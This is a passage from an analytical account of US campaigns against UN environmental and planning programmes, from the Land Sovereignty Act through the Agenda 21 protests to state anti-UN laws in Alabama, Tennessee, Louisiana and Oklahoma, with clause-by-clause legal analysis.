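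In 1998 the committee's inspectors recommended listing Australia's Kakadu National Park as in danger because of a uranium mine that the Australian government had approved. The government opposed the listing. Chenoweth flew to Paris the following July to speak against it, and the committee decided not to impose it. She conceded in her article that Australia could have ignored a listing, and that opponents who thought UNESCO owned such sites were mistaken. But she still feared what could happen when a government welcomed the committee's pressure, as Clinton's had.

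### The American Land Sovereignty Protection Act

Don Young, an Alaska Republican who chaired the House Committee on Resources, introduced the American Land Sovereignty Protection Act in June 1996. Later versions would have required both an act of Congress for every new World Heritage nomination and a prior finding that the nomination would not harm existing commercial uses within ten miles. They would also have ended every biosphere reserve that Congress did not specifically authorise.

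The bill had majority support in the House from the start but never got through the Senate:

| Year | House result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 246 to 178 in favour | Failed under a procedure that required two-thirds |
| 1997 | 236 to 191 in favour | No Senate vote |
| 1999 | Passed by voice vote | No Senate vote |
| 2001 | No vote | Died in the House |

In the 1997 vote, 33 Democrats supported the bill and 21 Republicans opposed it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 504*. The Clinton administration threatened a veto.

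Supporters had their best case against the biosphere reserves. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for federal land, and no statute or treaty authorised the programme. The State Department said that local committees prepared the nominations and obtained landowners' approval. That may have been the policy, but local officials from New York to New Mexico complained that nobody had consulted them before land in their area was nominated.

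The bill's supporters had much less evidence that the reserves had harmed anyone. Laurel MacLeod of Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian group, told the House Committee on Resources that three million acres of private land in the Adirondack mountains were heavily regulated, but New York State had imposed those rules in 1973, sixteen years before UNESCO recognised the reserve. Vento argued that requiring a separate law for each site would in practice end nominations, and that the bill's supporters were attacking a symbol because they could not repeal the conservation laws behind it.

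The campaign won a small cut in spending. In November 2000 Clinton signed a foreign aid law that barred the use of its money for contributions to the World Heritage Fund, which had received $450,000 from the United States the year before.

### American participation since 2000

The World Heritage Committee took Yellowstone off its danger list in 2003, and the U.S. Department of the Interior, by then under a Republican president, applauded the decision. The United States had 26 World Heritage sites by 2024. It has fewer biosphere reserves than in the 1990s because it withdrew seventeen from the network in 2017, leaving about thirty.

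The United States has still not ratified the Biodiversity Convention, which nearly every other country has joined. Helms's objection to it has held up better than Coffman's map. In 2022 the members adopted a goal of conserving 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, a figure that was not in the 1992 text. The goal is worldwide and does not assign a share to each country. President Biden had already set a 30 per cent goal for the United States in 2021, through an executive order that did not depend on the treaty, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

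Trump has also announced that the United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Leaving UNESCO will not by itself take the country out of the World Heritage Convention, which is a separate treaty. The United States stayed in the convention when it left UNESCO in 1984 and 2018.

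## The campaign against Agenda 21, 2009–2013

The 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro produced Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development, and opened the Biodiversity Convention for signature. Property-rights groups spent the 1990s fighting the convention, and most of their supporters never heard of Agenda 21. Twenty years after the summit, American activists attacked Agenda 21 more often than any other UN document, and in 2012 and early 2013 legislators in at least 26 states introduced measures against it.

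### What governments agreed to

Agenda 21 has forty chapters, on subjects from poverty and population to farming, sewage and radioactive waste. At the United Nations summit in Rio, 178 governments adopted it by consensus. President George H. W. Bush's administration joined them but declined to commit itself on foreign aid. Most chapters describe a problem, set objectives and list things that governments "should" do. *Chapter 28* called for most local authorities to consult their residents and agree on a "local Agenda 21" by 1996. The summit's staff estimated that international support for this work would cost about $1 million a year worldwide.

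Agenda 21 is not legally binding. It has no ratification clause, penalties or court, so no president sent it to the Senate. Some supporters thought the United States should carry it out anyway, which was the attitude sovereigntists feared. The environmental lawyer John Dernbach argued that a public promise still counted, and that the plan's legal status was "simply irrelevant" for a country that wanted to lead.

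Dernbach, however, complained that Washington had done almost nothing. For *U.S. Adherence to Its Agenda 21 Commitments* (Dernbach, 1997), he and a class of law students looked for the summit's effects on federal law and policy over five years and found very few. President Clinton had appointed a President's Council on Sustainable Development in 1993, with members from business, labour, government and environmental groups. Its 1996 report, *Sustainable America*, recommended 154 actions, which the council had no power to carry out, and never mentioned Agenda 21. The main exception to this inaction was modest federal help for local planning, including money for a Joint Center for Sustainable Communities run by associations of counties and mayors. In late 1996 only 19 of the world's 1,812 local Agenda 21 programmes were in the United States.

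American cities did more through ICLEI, an association that local governments founded in 1990 at a congress held at UN headquarters. It offered members a five-step programme for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, setting a target, writing a plan, carrying it out and checking the results. Many members never completed any of the steps. Membership grew almost fivefold between 2005 and 2010 (Krause, 2015, *How US cities dropped climate protection commitments*), as cities took up the climate policy that the federal government had declined to adopt.

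### Why it became a cause after 2009

Tom DeWeese, who founded the American Policy Center in 1988, attacked Agenda 21 almost as soon as it appeared, and the John Birch Society sent a correspondent to Rio. For years their audience was small. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that arose in 2009 against federal bailouts and spending, gave them a much larger one, including local groups whose members were willing to attend county meetings.

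The housing crash had also made people angry about property. *Focus on Agenda 21 Should Not Divert Attention from Homegrown Anti-Growth Policies* (Schaefer, Cox and Utt 2011), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, put part of the blame for the crash on "smart growth", the practice of steering new building into compact areas near public transport. It argued that land-use rules had pushed up prices and forced buyers into too much debt, citing foreclosures in California, Florida, Arizona and Nevada. Arizona and Nevada fit this explanation badly, because Phoenix and Las Vegas had been building new suburbs very quickly.

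Meanwhile, federal money was making local planning more visible. The 2009 stimulus law included $3.2 billion in energy grants, which many cities spent on sustainability projects. In 2010 the Department of Housing and Urban Development awarded nearly $100 million to 45 regions to plan housing, transport and environmental protection together. Stimulus money also helped utilities install smart meters, which record a household's electricity use at short intervals. Within a year or two, a homeowner might hear about a regional plan, a city sustainability office and a new smart meter, all described in similar terms.

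In 2011 Glenn Beck waved a copy of Agenda 21 on his Fox News show and warned that its supporters would "suck all the blood" out of American communities. The next year he and Harriet Parke published a novel, *Agenda 21*, whose heroine lives in a planned settlement and walks on a pad to generate electricity. Stephens (2016), in *Understanding the Tea Party Response to Local Environmental Initiatives*, tracked internet searches and news articles and found that interest in Agenda 21 peaked between 2010 and 2012.

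### The case against the planners

Rosa Koire, a lifelong Democrat and a feminist, was an unusual opponent of the UN. She appraised commercial property in California and specialised in eminent domain, the power of governments to take land for compensation. She came to the issue through a fight over redevelopment in Santa Rosa, founded Democrats Against UN Agenda 21 and wrote *Behind the Green Mask* (2011).

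Koire, DeWeese and the Birch Society predicted tyranny, but their argument about how the plan reached American towns doesn't depend on that prediction. In their account, a president accepted a programme for changing how people live, and the Senate did not vote on it because it was not a treaty. His successor had an appointed council adapt it for the United States. Federal agencies then paid regions to make similar plans, while ICLEI and private consultants supplied towns with ready-made targets. Boards that were not directly elected drew up the plans. Officials invited residents to workshops, where facilitators offered only choices that led to the same result. When a landowner discovered that he could not build, every official he complained to could say that the policy had come from somewhere else.

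Christian Gomez's Birch Society booklet, *Agenda 21 and You* (2011), correctly explained that the plan was "soft law" and needed no Senate vote. But it also said that Clinton had "implemented" the plan, which Dernbach's review contradicts. Gomez also treated the council's suggestions as orders. He predicted that its hope for more people to join civic organisations would lead to compulsory labour, and that its wish to stabilise the population through reproductive health services and better opportunities for women would lead to a one-child policy like China's. His most alarming quotation, about a "profound reorientation of all human society", came from Daniel Sitarz's commentary in a 1993 book about the plan, not from the text that governments had adopted.

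Campaigners had better evidence in a 1998 paper by J. Gary Lawrence, a former planning director of Seattle who had advised Clinton's council. He told a British audience that an openly UN-backed planning process would provoke Americans who feared one-world government. "So, we call our processes something else", he wrote, and gave smart growth as an example. At least one well-placed planner therefore saw UN-backed planning and smart growth as much the same thing and preferred not to mention the UN. His remark doesn't show that smart growth came from the UN, since Americans had been practising it for more than twenty years.

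Schaefer and his colleagues, who disliked Agenda 21, traced such policies to California and Oregon in the early 1970s and, before that, to Britain in the 1920s. In *Agenda 21*, a guide for lawyers, Dernbach (2013) found the plan's central idea in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. He added that the plan advises respect for private property and never mentions smart growth or smart meters. He was right about the terms, but the Heritage writers described the substance more accurately. Chapter 7 asks governments to encourage "development patterns that reduce transport demand", which describes smart growth without using the term. Other passages blame consumption in industrialised countries for much of the damage to the environment, so campaigners had grounds for reading the plan as critical of American suburban life.

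Both sides of that disagreement accepted that the policies had domestic roots. Schaefer and his colleagues thought it worthwhile for towns to leave ICLEI, but warned that people who focused on the UN would let homegrown regulation through. In *The Agenda 21 Hobgoblin*, published on a Virginia public policy blog, O'Keefe (2012) accused Tea Party members of using fear of the UN to further their anti-government aims.

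The complaint about grants and boards is sounder than the one about the UN. Washington did pay for regional plans, and the boards that wrote them were mostly local politicians elected to other offices. But Congress had approved the money, and states often required the plans. Koire prepared a lawsuit against Plan Bay Area, a growth plan for the San Francisco region that her group's website equated with Agenda 21. California's legislature had required the plan in a 2008 climate law, which left zoning to cities and counties. Joining ICLEI was also up to town councils.

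Activists had good reason to be dissatisfied with public consultation. Trapenberg Frick, Weinzimmer and Waddell (2014), in *Stopping the UN's Agenda 21 policy on sustainable development*, describe a widespread belief that planners had "rigged" the process and chosen the outcome beforehand. "The towns may be different, but the plans are not", one conservative told them. Gomez describes a workshop in Contra Costa County, California, where a woman asked whether preserving open space meant that the government could take people's property. The spokesman replied that the session was about "what's important to you", but her question about eminent domain was reasonable and deserved an answer regardless of the UN's involvement.

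Opponents of smart meters also made a strong claim alongside weak ones. In January 2013, police in Naperville, Illinois, arrested two women who tried to stop meters from being installed. Opponents there had no good evidence that the meters caused illness. But in 2018 a federal appeals court agreed with them that the city was conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment when it collected readings every fifteen minutes, though it ruled the search reasonable.

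### Baldwin County and other local fights

In Missoula, Montana, officials called the police to calm a meeting about $1,200 in ICLEI dues. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC, 2012) reported that, after protests, Maine's governor had cancelled a plan to relieve congestion on a busy road. In an interview with Morris (2014) for the Fortune article *Agenda 21*, Koire defended disruption, saying that sometimes the only way to block a plan was to "really shut down a meeting". She believed that officials designed the meetings to prevent genuine input. However, shutting them down also silenced any neighbours who had come to support the plan.

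The campaign had one of its clearest victories in Baldwin County, Alabama, which lies between Mobile Bay and the Florida border. The county's population nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, to about 182,000. In 2009 the county adopted Horizon 2025, a plan to direct new building toward existing communities and keep more of the countryside open. The plan itself did not zone any land. Outside the towns, county zoning applied only in districts whose voters had approved it.

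Activists nevertheless said that Horizon 2025 was Agenda 21 under another name. In 2012, the year Alabama's legislature unanimously passed a law against the UN plan, the county commissioners gave in and rescinded Horizon 2025. Arthur Dyas, who chaired the appointed planning and zoning commission, said Horizon 2025 "had nothing to do with Agenda 21" and that a county commissioner had "just about shouted me down" when he objected. All nine members of his commission resigned, calling the pretext "devoid of relevance and merit" in a letter quoted in the Southern Poverty Law Center report *Agenda 21* (Beirich, Potok and colleagues, 2014).

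The opponents won in Baldwin County by persuading elected officials to overrule appointed ones. If the UN or ICLEI had been in control, the commissioners could not have repealed the plan with a vote. The planners lost three years of work, but they had no right to expect their plan to survive if the people who had adopted it changed their minds.

Critics of the campaign also made mistakes. Beirich and her colleagues write that voters in Carroll County, Maryland, removed all five county commissioners for supporting ICLEI. The county had only three commissioners before the 2010 election, when the board expanded to five. The new board did leave ICLEI soon afterwards.

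### Cities leaving ICLEI

Some activist websites claimed that more than 135 American cities had left ICLEI. That total is plausible, since Krause puts peak membership at about 700 in 2010 and the fall over the next two years at more than 20 per cent, or roughly 140 members. It is harder to say how many left because of the campaign. The Huffington Post attributed 29 departures to it by October 2012.

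Krause and two colleagues tested possible reasons for leaving ICLEI on 526 cities that had been members at some point between 2007 and 2012. Cities that voted more heavily Republican in the 2012 presidential election were more likely to leave, but cities with active Tea Party groups were no more likely to leave than others. A city's finances made no meaningful difference. Each step of the programme a city completed made it about 4 per cent more likely to stay, and a city that had finished the whole programme, both for its own operations and for the wider community, was almost 40 per cent less likely to leave than one that had completed nothing.

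These results count against the idea that protesters drove cities out one by one. The campaign may still have had an effect, because its videos and pamphlets could reach a Republican council in a town without an active Tea Party group. Krause herself thinks it influenced some cities.

Leaving ICLEI seems to have changed little. *Back-pedaling or continuing quietly* (Yi, Krause and Feiock, 2017) compared surveys of cities from 2010 and 2014 and found that those that left carried out about as many sustainability measures as those that stayed. Campaigners who hoped to end the policies by ending the membership were disappointed. The finding weakens their theory that ICLEI was imposing the policies, since cities continued them without it.

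### The Republican Party and the model bill

On 13 January 2012 the Republican National Committee passed a resolution calling Agenda 21 a "comprehensive plan of extreme environmentalism, social engineering, and global political control". The American Tradition Partnership, an activist group, credited its lawyer, James Bopp, with its passage in *ATP lauds their attorney, Jim Bopp, for passing resolution exposing Agenda 21*. The resolution got little notice until The New York Times reported it three weeks later, according to Grist's *Paranoia strikes deep*. Newt Gingrich, then running for president, promised to repudiate Agenda 21.

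The party's national platform that August was briefer and calmer than the resolution in opposing Agenda 21, which a Republican president had accepted twenty years earlier. It left out the warning of "socialist/communist redistribution of wealth" and said, "We strongly reject the U.N. Agenda 21 as erosive of American sovereignty", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Republican Platform Opposes Agenda 21* (2012).

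The John Birch Society offered legislators *A Model Stop Agenda 21 Bill for State Legislatures*, which contains the same phrase about social engineering and global political control as the committee's resolution. The model bill concedes that Agenda 21 does not legally bind any American government, though it wrongly calls the plan an unratified treaty. It also alleges that Agenda 21 policy treats national sovereignty as a "social injustice", but the declaration that governments adopted alongside the plan at Rio affirms each country's sovereign right to use its own resources.

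The bill would have had much wider effects than its title suggests. It would have barred a state and its local governments from joining, paying or receiving money from ICLEI "or any other organization" that promotes Agenda 21, sustainable development or smart growth. In 2012 that arguably described several federal agencies, so a court that read the bill literally might have barred a state from accepting federal housing and transport grants.

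Legislators borrowed the wording. Six Republicans introduced *Senate Resolution 730* (2012) in the Georgia Senate twelve days after the national committee's vote. It repeats the phrase exactly, but it did not pass. The Kansas House of Representatives passed *House Resolution No. 6032* (2012), which changes "extreme environmentalism" to "environmental extremism".

### Bills in 26 states

Trapenberg Frick and colleagues made the fullest study of these measures. They built a database of all fifty states, with figures mostly from around 2010, to look for characteristics that made a legislature more likely to take up the subject. They also interviewed 21 participants and observers, paying particular attention to Arizona.

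Only Alabama enacted a binding law during the study period. Missouri's legislature passed a binding bill, but the governor vetoed it. Kansas, South Dakota, Tennessee and Utah passed resolutions, which have no legal force. Another 31 measures failed. About a third of the failed bills that needed both chambers passed one, often on party lines. In Arizona, the state Chamber of Commerce helped defeat a bill by arguing that it could drive away companies with their own sustainability plans.

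Such measures were more likely in states with a larger Republican vote, more owner-occupied homes, more military jobs, fewer households without a car, greater income inequality and higher public spending on social services. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it cannot show which characteristics mattered, because there are only fifty states to compare and many are alike in several of these respects. The interviews are more informative about motives. Activists regarded a bill that had passed one chamber as a promising start, and hoped even a symbolic resolution would make officials nervous about adopting similar plans.

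### How many people had an opinion

In March 2012 the American Planning Association, the planners' professional body, commissioned a survey of 1,300 Americans, partly because of the protests. Eighty-five per cent did not know enough about Agenda 21 to have an opinion, 9 per cent supported it and 6 per cent opposed it. The association's president, Mitchell Silver, told the UNC Charlotte Urban Institute for its article *Amid sustainability criticism, poll finds public prefers planning* that the results confirmed the opponents were "a very vocal minority".

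The New American's *The American Planning Association and Its Faulty Handbook* objected that planners were using the poll to dismiss opponents as a "lunatic fringe". The association had an interest in the result, but the poll found similarly little support for Agenda 21. If the figures were accurate, about 14 million adults opposed the plan, far more than the activists needed to fill county meetings. Opinion on planning itself was much less favourable to the campaign. Two-thirds of respondents thought their community needed more planning, and only 22 per cent of Republicans thought market forces alone would improve the economy and create jobs.

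## State laws against UN programs, from Alabama in 2012 to Tennessee in 2025

Alabama's 2012 law, the only binding one to come out of the campaign's first years, is three paragraphs long. LegiScan's *AL SB477* (2012) records votes of 32 to 0 in the Senate on 26 April and 96 to 0 in the House on 16 May. Governor Robert Bentley, a Republican, hesitated before signing, probably because he feared losing federal money. *Alabama Adopts First Official State Ban on UN Agenda 21* (Newman, 2012) reports that a local group, the Alliance for Citizens Rights, kept quiet while the bill was in the legislature and then urged citizens to contact Bentley's office. Legislators in other states have since written broader bans, and since 2024 Tennessee has let individuals sue to enforce one of them. How much these laws forbid depends on a few phrases, several of which Tennessee took from Alabama.

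### Alabama's act, clause by clause

The main clause, now in the Code of Alabama's *Limitation on Certain Environmental or Developmental Policies Affecting Property Rights* (2022), applies to the state and every public body in it. It bars them from adopting or implementing policy recommendations that "deliberately or inadvertently" restrict private property rights "without due process", as may be required by recommendations "originating in, or traceable to" Agenda 21.

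The phrase "traceable to" sounds very broad, and the act provides no test for it. An opponent of compact building could trace an ordinance to chapter 7 of Agenda 21, while a planner could trace the same ordinance to Oregon in the 1970s. Officials also could not defend themselves by saying they had not meant to restrict anyone's property.

The words "without due process" remove most of this protection. The Fourteenth Amendment already forbids states from depriving anyone of property without due process, and since *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926) the U.S. Supreme Court has accepted that ordinary zoning can meet that standard. A council that gives notice, holds a hearing and lets owners appeal normally meets it. A town could therefore copy a page of Agenda 21 into its zoning code, reduce what a landowner may build and still comply with the act. Supporters could answer that courts try not to read a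 statute as having no effect, and that "infringe or restrict" covers smaller losses than the Constitution's "deprive". Even then, the clause would guarantee the owner only a fair procedure and would not protect him from a properly adopted rule that costs him money.

The same clause covers other international laws and plans that conflict with the state or US constitution. That part adds little, because officials already had no power to carry out anything unconstitutional.

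The last paragraph has more force because it has no due process condition. It bars public bodies from paying, taking money from or making agreements with organisations that the UN has "accredited and enlisted" to help with Agenda 21, "as defined in Agenda 21". Agenda 21 contains no such definition. It discusses non-governmental organisations in general and names many organisations, including ICLEI, the World Bank and various UN agencies. The John Birch Society's model bill named ICLEI as its target, but Alabama's legislators left the name out. A court might apply the paragraph to almost nobody, to the organisations that Agenda 21 mentions, or to any charity with an interest in the environment.

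### Bills and resolutions elsewhere, 2012–2013

Opponents in other states used that uncertainty in their arguments. In Oklahoma, UNA-OKC (2013), a blog by local supporters of the UN, warned that one bill would stop universities from buying reports from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Meteorological Organization. When the state House debated a similar bill by Sally Kern, a Republican, Democrats asked her how a city should identify the forbidden organisations, according to KGOU's *House Spends Evening Debating United Nations Takeover* (2013). The House passed the bill by 67 to 17 on 13 March 2013, but it died in a Senate committee, as LegiScan's *OK HB1412* (2013) shows. The committee's chairman, Cliff Branan, also a Republican, refused to give the bill a hearing and called its premise a "fringe conspiracy", in a remark quoted in Oklahoma Constitution's *Conservative Legislation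 Stalls in State Senate*.

Missouri came closest to joining Alabama. The summary in the Missouri Senate's *SB 265* (2013) describes the same two bans, on property policies and on dealings with organisations. Governor Jay Nixon, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 1 July 2013. According to Missourinet's *Nixon axes Agenda 21 legislation* (2013), he objected that local officials would have to "become international law experts" to do their jobs, and his office claimed that the bill contained more mandates than Agenda 21.

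In September the Missouri Senate voted 24 to 6 to override the veto, but the House got only 107 of the 109 votes it needed. Two Republicans had voted with the Democrats. MoBikeFed, a cycling and walking group that lobbied against the bill, wrote in *Veto Session* (2013) that it feared losing public money under the organisations clause. The fear had some basis, because witnesses at the hearings had cited bicycle paths around St Louis as the kind of "land grab" the bill would stop.

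Arizona's Senate passed a ban in March 2012, but the House adjourned on 3 May without voting on it. A spokeswoman for the mayor of Phoenix said the one-page bill was so sweeping "that we didn't know what it could impact", according to Truthout's *Bill to Ban Sustainability and Climate Change Action Fails in Arizona*. In Tennessee, legislative analysts warned that a ban might prevent the state from carrying out environmental regulations and cost it federal funds. The legislature let the ban die and instead passed a no-cost resolution condemning Agenda 21.

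New Hampshire's House passed a ban that spring, according to Newman, but CityLab's *The Geography of the Anti-Agenda 21 Movement* (2014) does not list New Hampshire among the five states that had adopted laws or resolutions by November 2013.

Alabama's unanimous vote is puzzling because Missouri's Democrats opposed almost the same text. The most likely explanation is that few people noticed Alabama's bill. Newman complained that the mainstream press had barely mentioned it, and its main backers had deliberately avoided attention. Missouri's bill faced opposition from a governor who publicised its defects and from local groups that stood to lose grants.

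### Tennessee's laws of 2023 and 2024

Tennessee dropped its first proposed ban in 2012 and passed one in 2023. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 479* (2023) follows Alabama's wording closely but covers recommendations traceable to any part of the UN. It names the 2030 Agenda, the non-binding plan with 17 Sustainable Development Goals that succeeded Agenda 21 in 2015, and the UN's proposal to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The New American's *Tennessee Bans Agenda 2030, Other Globalist UN Schemes* celebrated the passage of a type of bill that usually fails. The law's property clause keeps the words "without due process", so it has the same weakness as Alabama's.

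Its organisations clause is easier to apply because it does not depend on a nonexistent definition. It bars agreements with, and payments to, groups "described in or promoted by" the UN plans. It omits Alabama's separate ban on accepting money from such groups, though the ban on agreements would cover most grants from them.

The legislature strengthened the law the next year and, in the same session, called for the United States to leave the UN. The amendment, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 877* (2024), took effect on 1 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *TN SB2743* (2024). Every local government must now certify with its annual audit that it has not "sought or received a grant in intentional pursuit of" a policy that the property clause forbids. A mayor or other senior official signs the Tennessee Comptroller's *Written Attestation*, a one-sentence form with blanks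 for the name, place and year.

Most mayors should be able to sign the certificate honestly, because a town violates the ban only if it intentionally pursues a policy that restricts property without due process. A mayor who took a grant for equipment to cut the city's electricity bill would not be lying, even if the UN recommends that equipment. The amendment sets no penalty for a false certificate, though other laws on false official statements might apply.

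The right to sue is more serious. Anyone who believes that a local government has broken either the property clause or the organisations clause may sue it. The judge must make the losing side pay the winner's costs and legal fees, and may award a successful plaintiff actual and punitive damages. The text does not require the plaintiff to have lost anything, so a court would have to decide whether an uninjured resident could sue. The right applies only to local governments, although state agencies must obey the same bans.

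### A city that pays ICLEI dues

Suppose a city of 60,000 people pays ICLEI $2,000 a year for software and advice on measuring its greenhouse gas emissions. Alabama's property clause would not prohibit this, because a subscription does not restrict how anyone may use land. The organisations clause might prohibit it. A resident would argue that chapter 7 of Agenda 21 names ICLEI as a group through which cities should cooperate. The city would answer that mentioning an organisation does not define it as an agent of the UN. If the judge sided with the resident, the dues would be illegal. But the act provides no penalty and no special right to sue, so the resident would probably have to rely on taxpayers' general right to challenge unlawful spending.

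In Tennessee the resident would have a better case, because ICLEI more easily fits the phrase "described in or promoted by". The mayor could still sign the yearly certificate, which covers grants but not dues. But if the city lost the lawsuit, it would have to pay the resident's lawyers, and perhaps punitive damages, over a $2,000 subscription. If the resident's claim failed, the resident would have to pay the city's lawyers. A cautious city attorney would probably advise the council to leave ICLEI and buy similar software elsewhere, and the emissions work could continue.

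### Denying the UN any jurisdiction

Florida moved towards a different approach in 2023, when it barred public bodies from enforcing an international health organisation's guidelines unless state law authorised it. Louisiana and Oklahoma took that approach in 2024, while the WHO's members were negotiating a pandemic agreement and amending their rules on disease outbreaks.

According to the official digest of the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 395 (SB 133)* (2024), the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum have no "jurisdiction or power" in the state, and no public body there may enforce or implement their rules, fees or mandates. The World Economic Forum, a private Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, has no power to make rules for anyone. The Tenth Amendment Center (2024), which encourages states to resist federal power, considered the ban on state and local cooperation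 the practical part of the law.

The digest refers to "tax policy", but the act lists "tax, policy" as separate items, as quoted in *2 States Pass Bills Saying WHO Has ‘No Authority’* (2024), an article in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site. With the comma, the act bars Louisiana's public hospitals from implementing a WHO "policy" of any kind. Read literally, that might include the WHO's checklist for safe surgery.

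Legislators in New Hampshire ran into this problem when they drafted a similar bill. The state licensed some foreign doctors because the WHO recognized their medical schools, and relied on a WHO directory for foreign pharmacists. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB584* (2025) had to use another directory for doctors and make an exception for pharmacists.

Oklahoma's SB 426 opens with the same denial of jurisdiction. According to The Washington Stand, it then denies force to WHO mandates that violate the US Constitution, which such mandates could not lawfully do anyway. It also exempts state and local bodies from complying with the three organisations' requirements. Tennessee followed in 2025 with SB 263, which took effect on 1 July, according to Open States' *SB 263* (2025). It bars state and local governments from collaborating with the three organisations or enforcing their mandates,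 according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

| Law | Senate | House | Signed | Source for the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama, Act 2012-598 | 32–0 | 96–0 | May 2012 | LegiScan |
| Tennessee, Public Chapter 479 | 25–6 | 66–22 | 17 May 2023 | The New American |
| Tennessee, Public Chapter 877 | 24–5 | 73–24 | 1 May 2024 | LegiScan |
| Louisiana, Act 395 | Unanimous | 69–22 | 28 May 2024 | The Washington Stand |
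| Oklahoma, SB 426 | Unclear | 74–19 | 5 June 2024 | The Washington Stand |
| Tennessee, SB 263 | 25–6 | 72–25 | 5 May 2025 | Open States |

The Washington Stand puts the Oklahoma Senate's vote at 48 to 8, which cannot be right, because the chamber has only 48 seats.

Several bills have failed. In 2024 New Hampshire's House shelved a bill that would have denied jurisdiction to the WHO and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Citizens Count, *HB 1156*, 2024). The next year the House voted 198 to 162 for HB 584, which would have let people sue local governments, but the Senate killed it on 8 May 2025.

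The most severe proposal came from Tennessee. The bill would have extended the state's ban to every international policymaking organisation and made a violation a felony, according to the Tennessee General Assembly Fiscal Review Committee's *SB 1231* (2025). LegiList's *HB 1264* (2025) shows the House version in committee, with no action after March 2025. An Oklahoma bill to forbid cooperation with federal officials carrying out international mandates died on 14 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *OK SB762* (2025).

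Louisiana's opening sentence has since appeared, with small changes, in three other states' bills: the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the jurisdiction of certain international organizations*, written for the 2025 session; the West Virginia Legislature's *Senate Bill 17* (2026); and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5129* (2026).

### What a state may refuse

A state cannot exempt itself from a treaty or a federal statute by declaring that the UN has no jurisdiction. If the president turned a Security Council embargo into federal rules, a bank in New Orleans would have to obey them, and federal agents could enforce them there. The Supremacy Clause directly binds state judges, so they would have to apply the rules too.

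But under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress could not order Louisiana's police or health department to run a federal program, whatever its origin. A state may also tell its cities which associations they can join, since cities get their powers from the state. These laws are therefore effective only where they restrict the state's own officials. If Oklahoma's bill had passed, the state could lawfully have refused to help federal agents, but no one could lawfully have used the bill to obstruct them.

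States have less freedom to refuse business when doing so interferes with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for trading with Burma, because it conflicted with Congress's own sanctions. A ban on paying ICLEI is much safer from such a challenge, since no federal statute requires or encourages cities to join.

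In 2004 Oklahoma's governor, Brad Henry, commuted Osbaldo Torres's death sentence to life in prison, citing a judgment that the International Court of Justice, a UN court, had issued six weeks earlier. Torres was among the Mexicans covered by the judgment, which Texas later refused to follow. Under SB 426, an opponent could accuse a governor who did what Henry did of implementing a UN mandate. The accusation would probably fail, because the governor's power to commute sentences comes from the state constitution. Still, the case shows that an American official can give effect to an international ruling that no American court would enforce, which is what these laws are meant to prevent.

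### The case for the laws and the case against them

The best argument for the laws starts from the fact that Agenda 21 is non-binding. Hahn (2024), writing for the Birch Society's magazine, argued that such plans "become very binding when they show up in laws passed by legislators", often in exchange for federal money. Voters have little direct recourse, because Congress cannot repeal a plan that was never law and the consultants involved are not elected. A state legislature is elected and has authority over every city and county, so it can require them to justify their policies on domestic grounds. On this view, a law is useful even if it only makes planners explain why their town needs a policy.

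Some supporters claim more than this. Frank Burt, a commissioner in Baldwin County, Alabama, reportedly warned that unless Agenda 21 was halted, the U.S. Supreme Court would give way to an international court in The Hague. The Supreme Court had ruled the other way in the Medellín case four years earlier. Reggie Littlejohn, a co-founder of the Sovereignty Coalition, told The Washington Stand that the Constitution had not given the federal government power over health care, so it could not cede that power to the WHO. *Missouri v. Holland*, the migratory birds case, is a serious obstacle to this argument. If a treaty did cover health care, a state statute could not override it.

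Critics have called the laws both pointless and dangerous. The SPLC made the first charge in *Fearing Global Dictatorship, Alabama Passes Pointless Law*. Schaefer and colleagues, conservatives who disliked Agenda 21, thought it posed little threat because it relied entirely on American governments to carry it out. Nixon thought the problem was imaginary but that the "headaches" for local governments would be "very real and costly". Both charges can be right because they apply to different clauses. The property clause mostly forbids what was already illegal, while the organisations clause could cut off harmless groups whose names appear in a UN document.

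Nixon also objected that Missouri's bill infringed the rights of local communities. This objection is awkward for supporters who defend local self-government against distant authority, because these laws let state legislators overrule a city whose voters want to belong to ICLEI. Supporters can fairly reply that a property owner may need protection from the majority on his own council. But then they are arguing for limits on government at every level, which has little to do with the UN. Dernbach concluded that the campaign's real target was sustainable development.

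### What the laws have changed

There is little public evidence of enforcement. Birmingham and Huntsville belonged to ICLEI when Alabama's law passed, and the SPLC thought they might have to withdraw, depending on how courts read it. The New American's *John Birch Society Member and Allies in Alabama Kill Local Agenda 21* gives the clearest account of anyone using the law. The council of Bayou La Batre, a small coastal town, was considering a zoning ordinance, partly to promote "eco-tourism". The ordinance failed after Jim Marshall, a Birch Society member, and Mark Estes, who worked in real estate, handed out literature against it and opponents argued that it would break state law.

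The legal argument was doubtful, since an ordinance adopted after public meetings would normally satisfy due process. It may still have helped, because a small-town council member has little reason to risk a lawsuit. But residents also feared for their property values and businesses, and one businessman gave Estes most of the credit.

Karen Trapenberg Frick, who studied the bills of 2012 and 2013, told CityLab that even measures nobody carried out could have a "chilling effect" on planning. According to the article, planning departments often avoided projects they expected to provoke protests. Such an effect would be hard to measure because there is no record of plans that nobody proposed. The protests themselves could also cause it, with or without a law.

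Tennessee's 2023 ban did not immediately end local memberships in ICLEI. In January 2024, Hahn found Knoxville and the Greater Nashville Regional Council on the association's map of members and told residents that they themselves would have to work to end the memberships. The New American's *Tennessee Legislators Add Teeth to Anti-Agenda 2030 Law, Call for UN Withdrawal* also named Chattanooga as a member and predicted that the right to sue would put pressure on all three.

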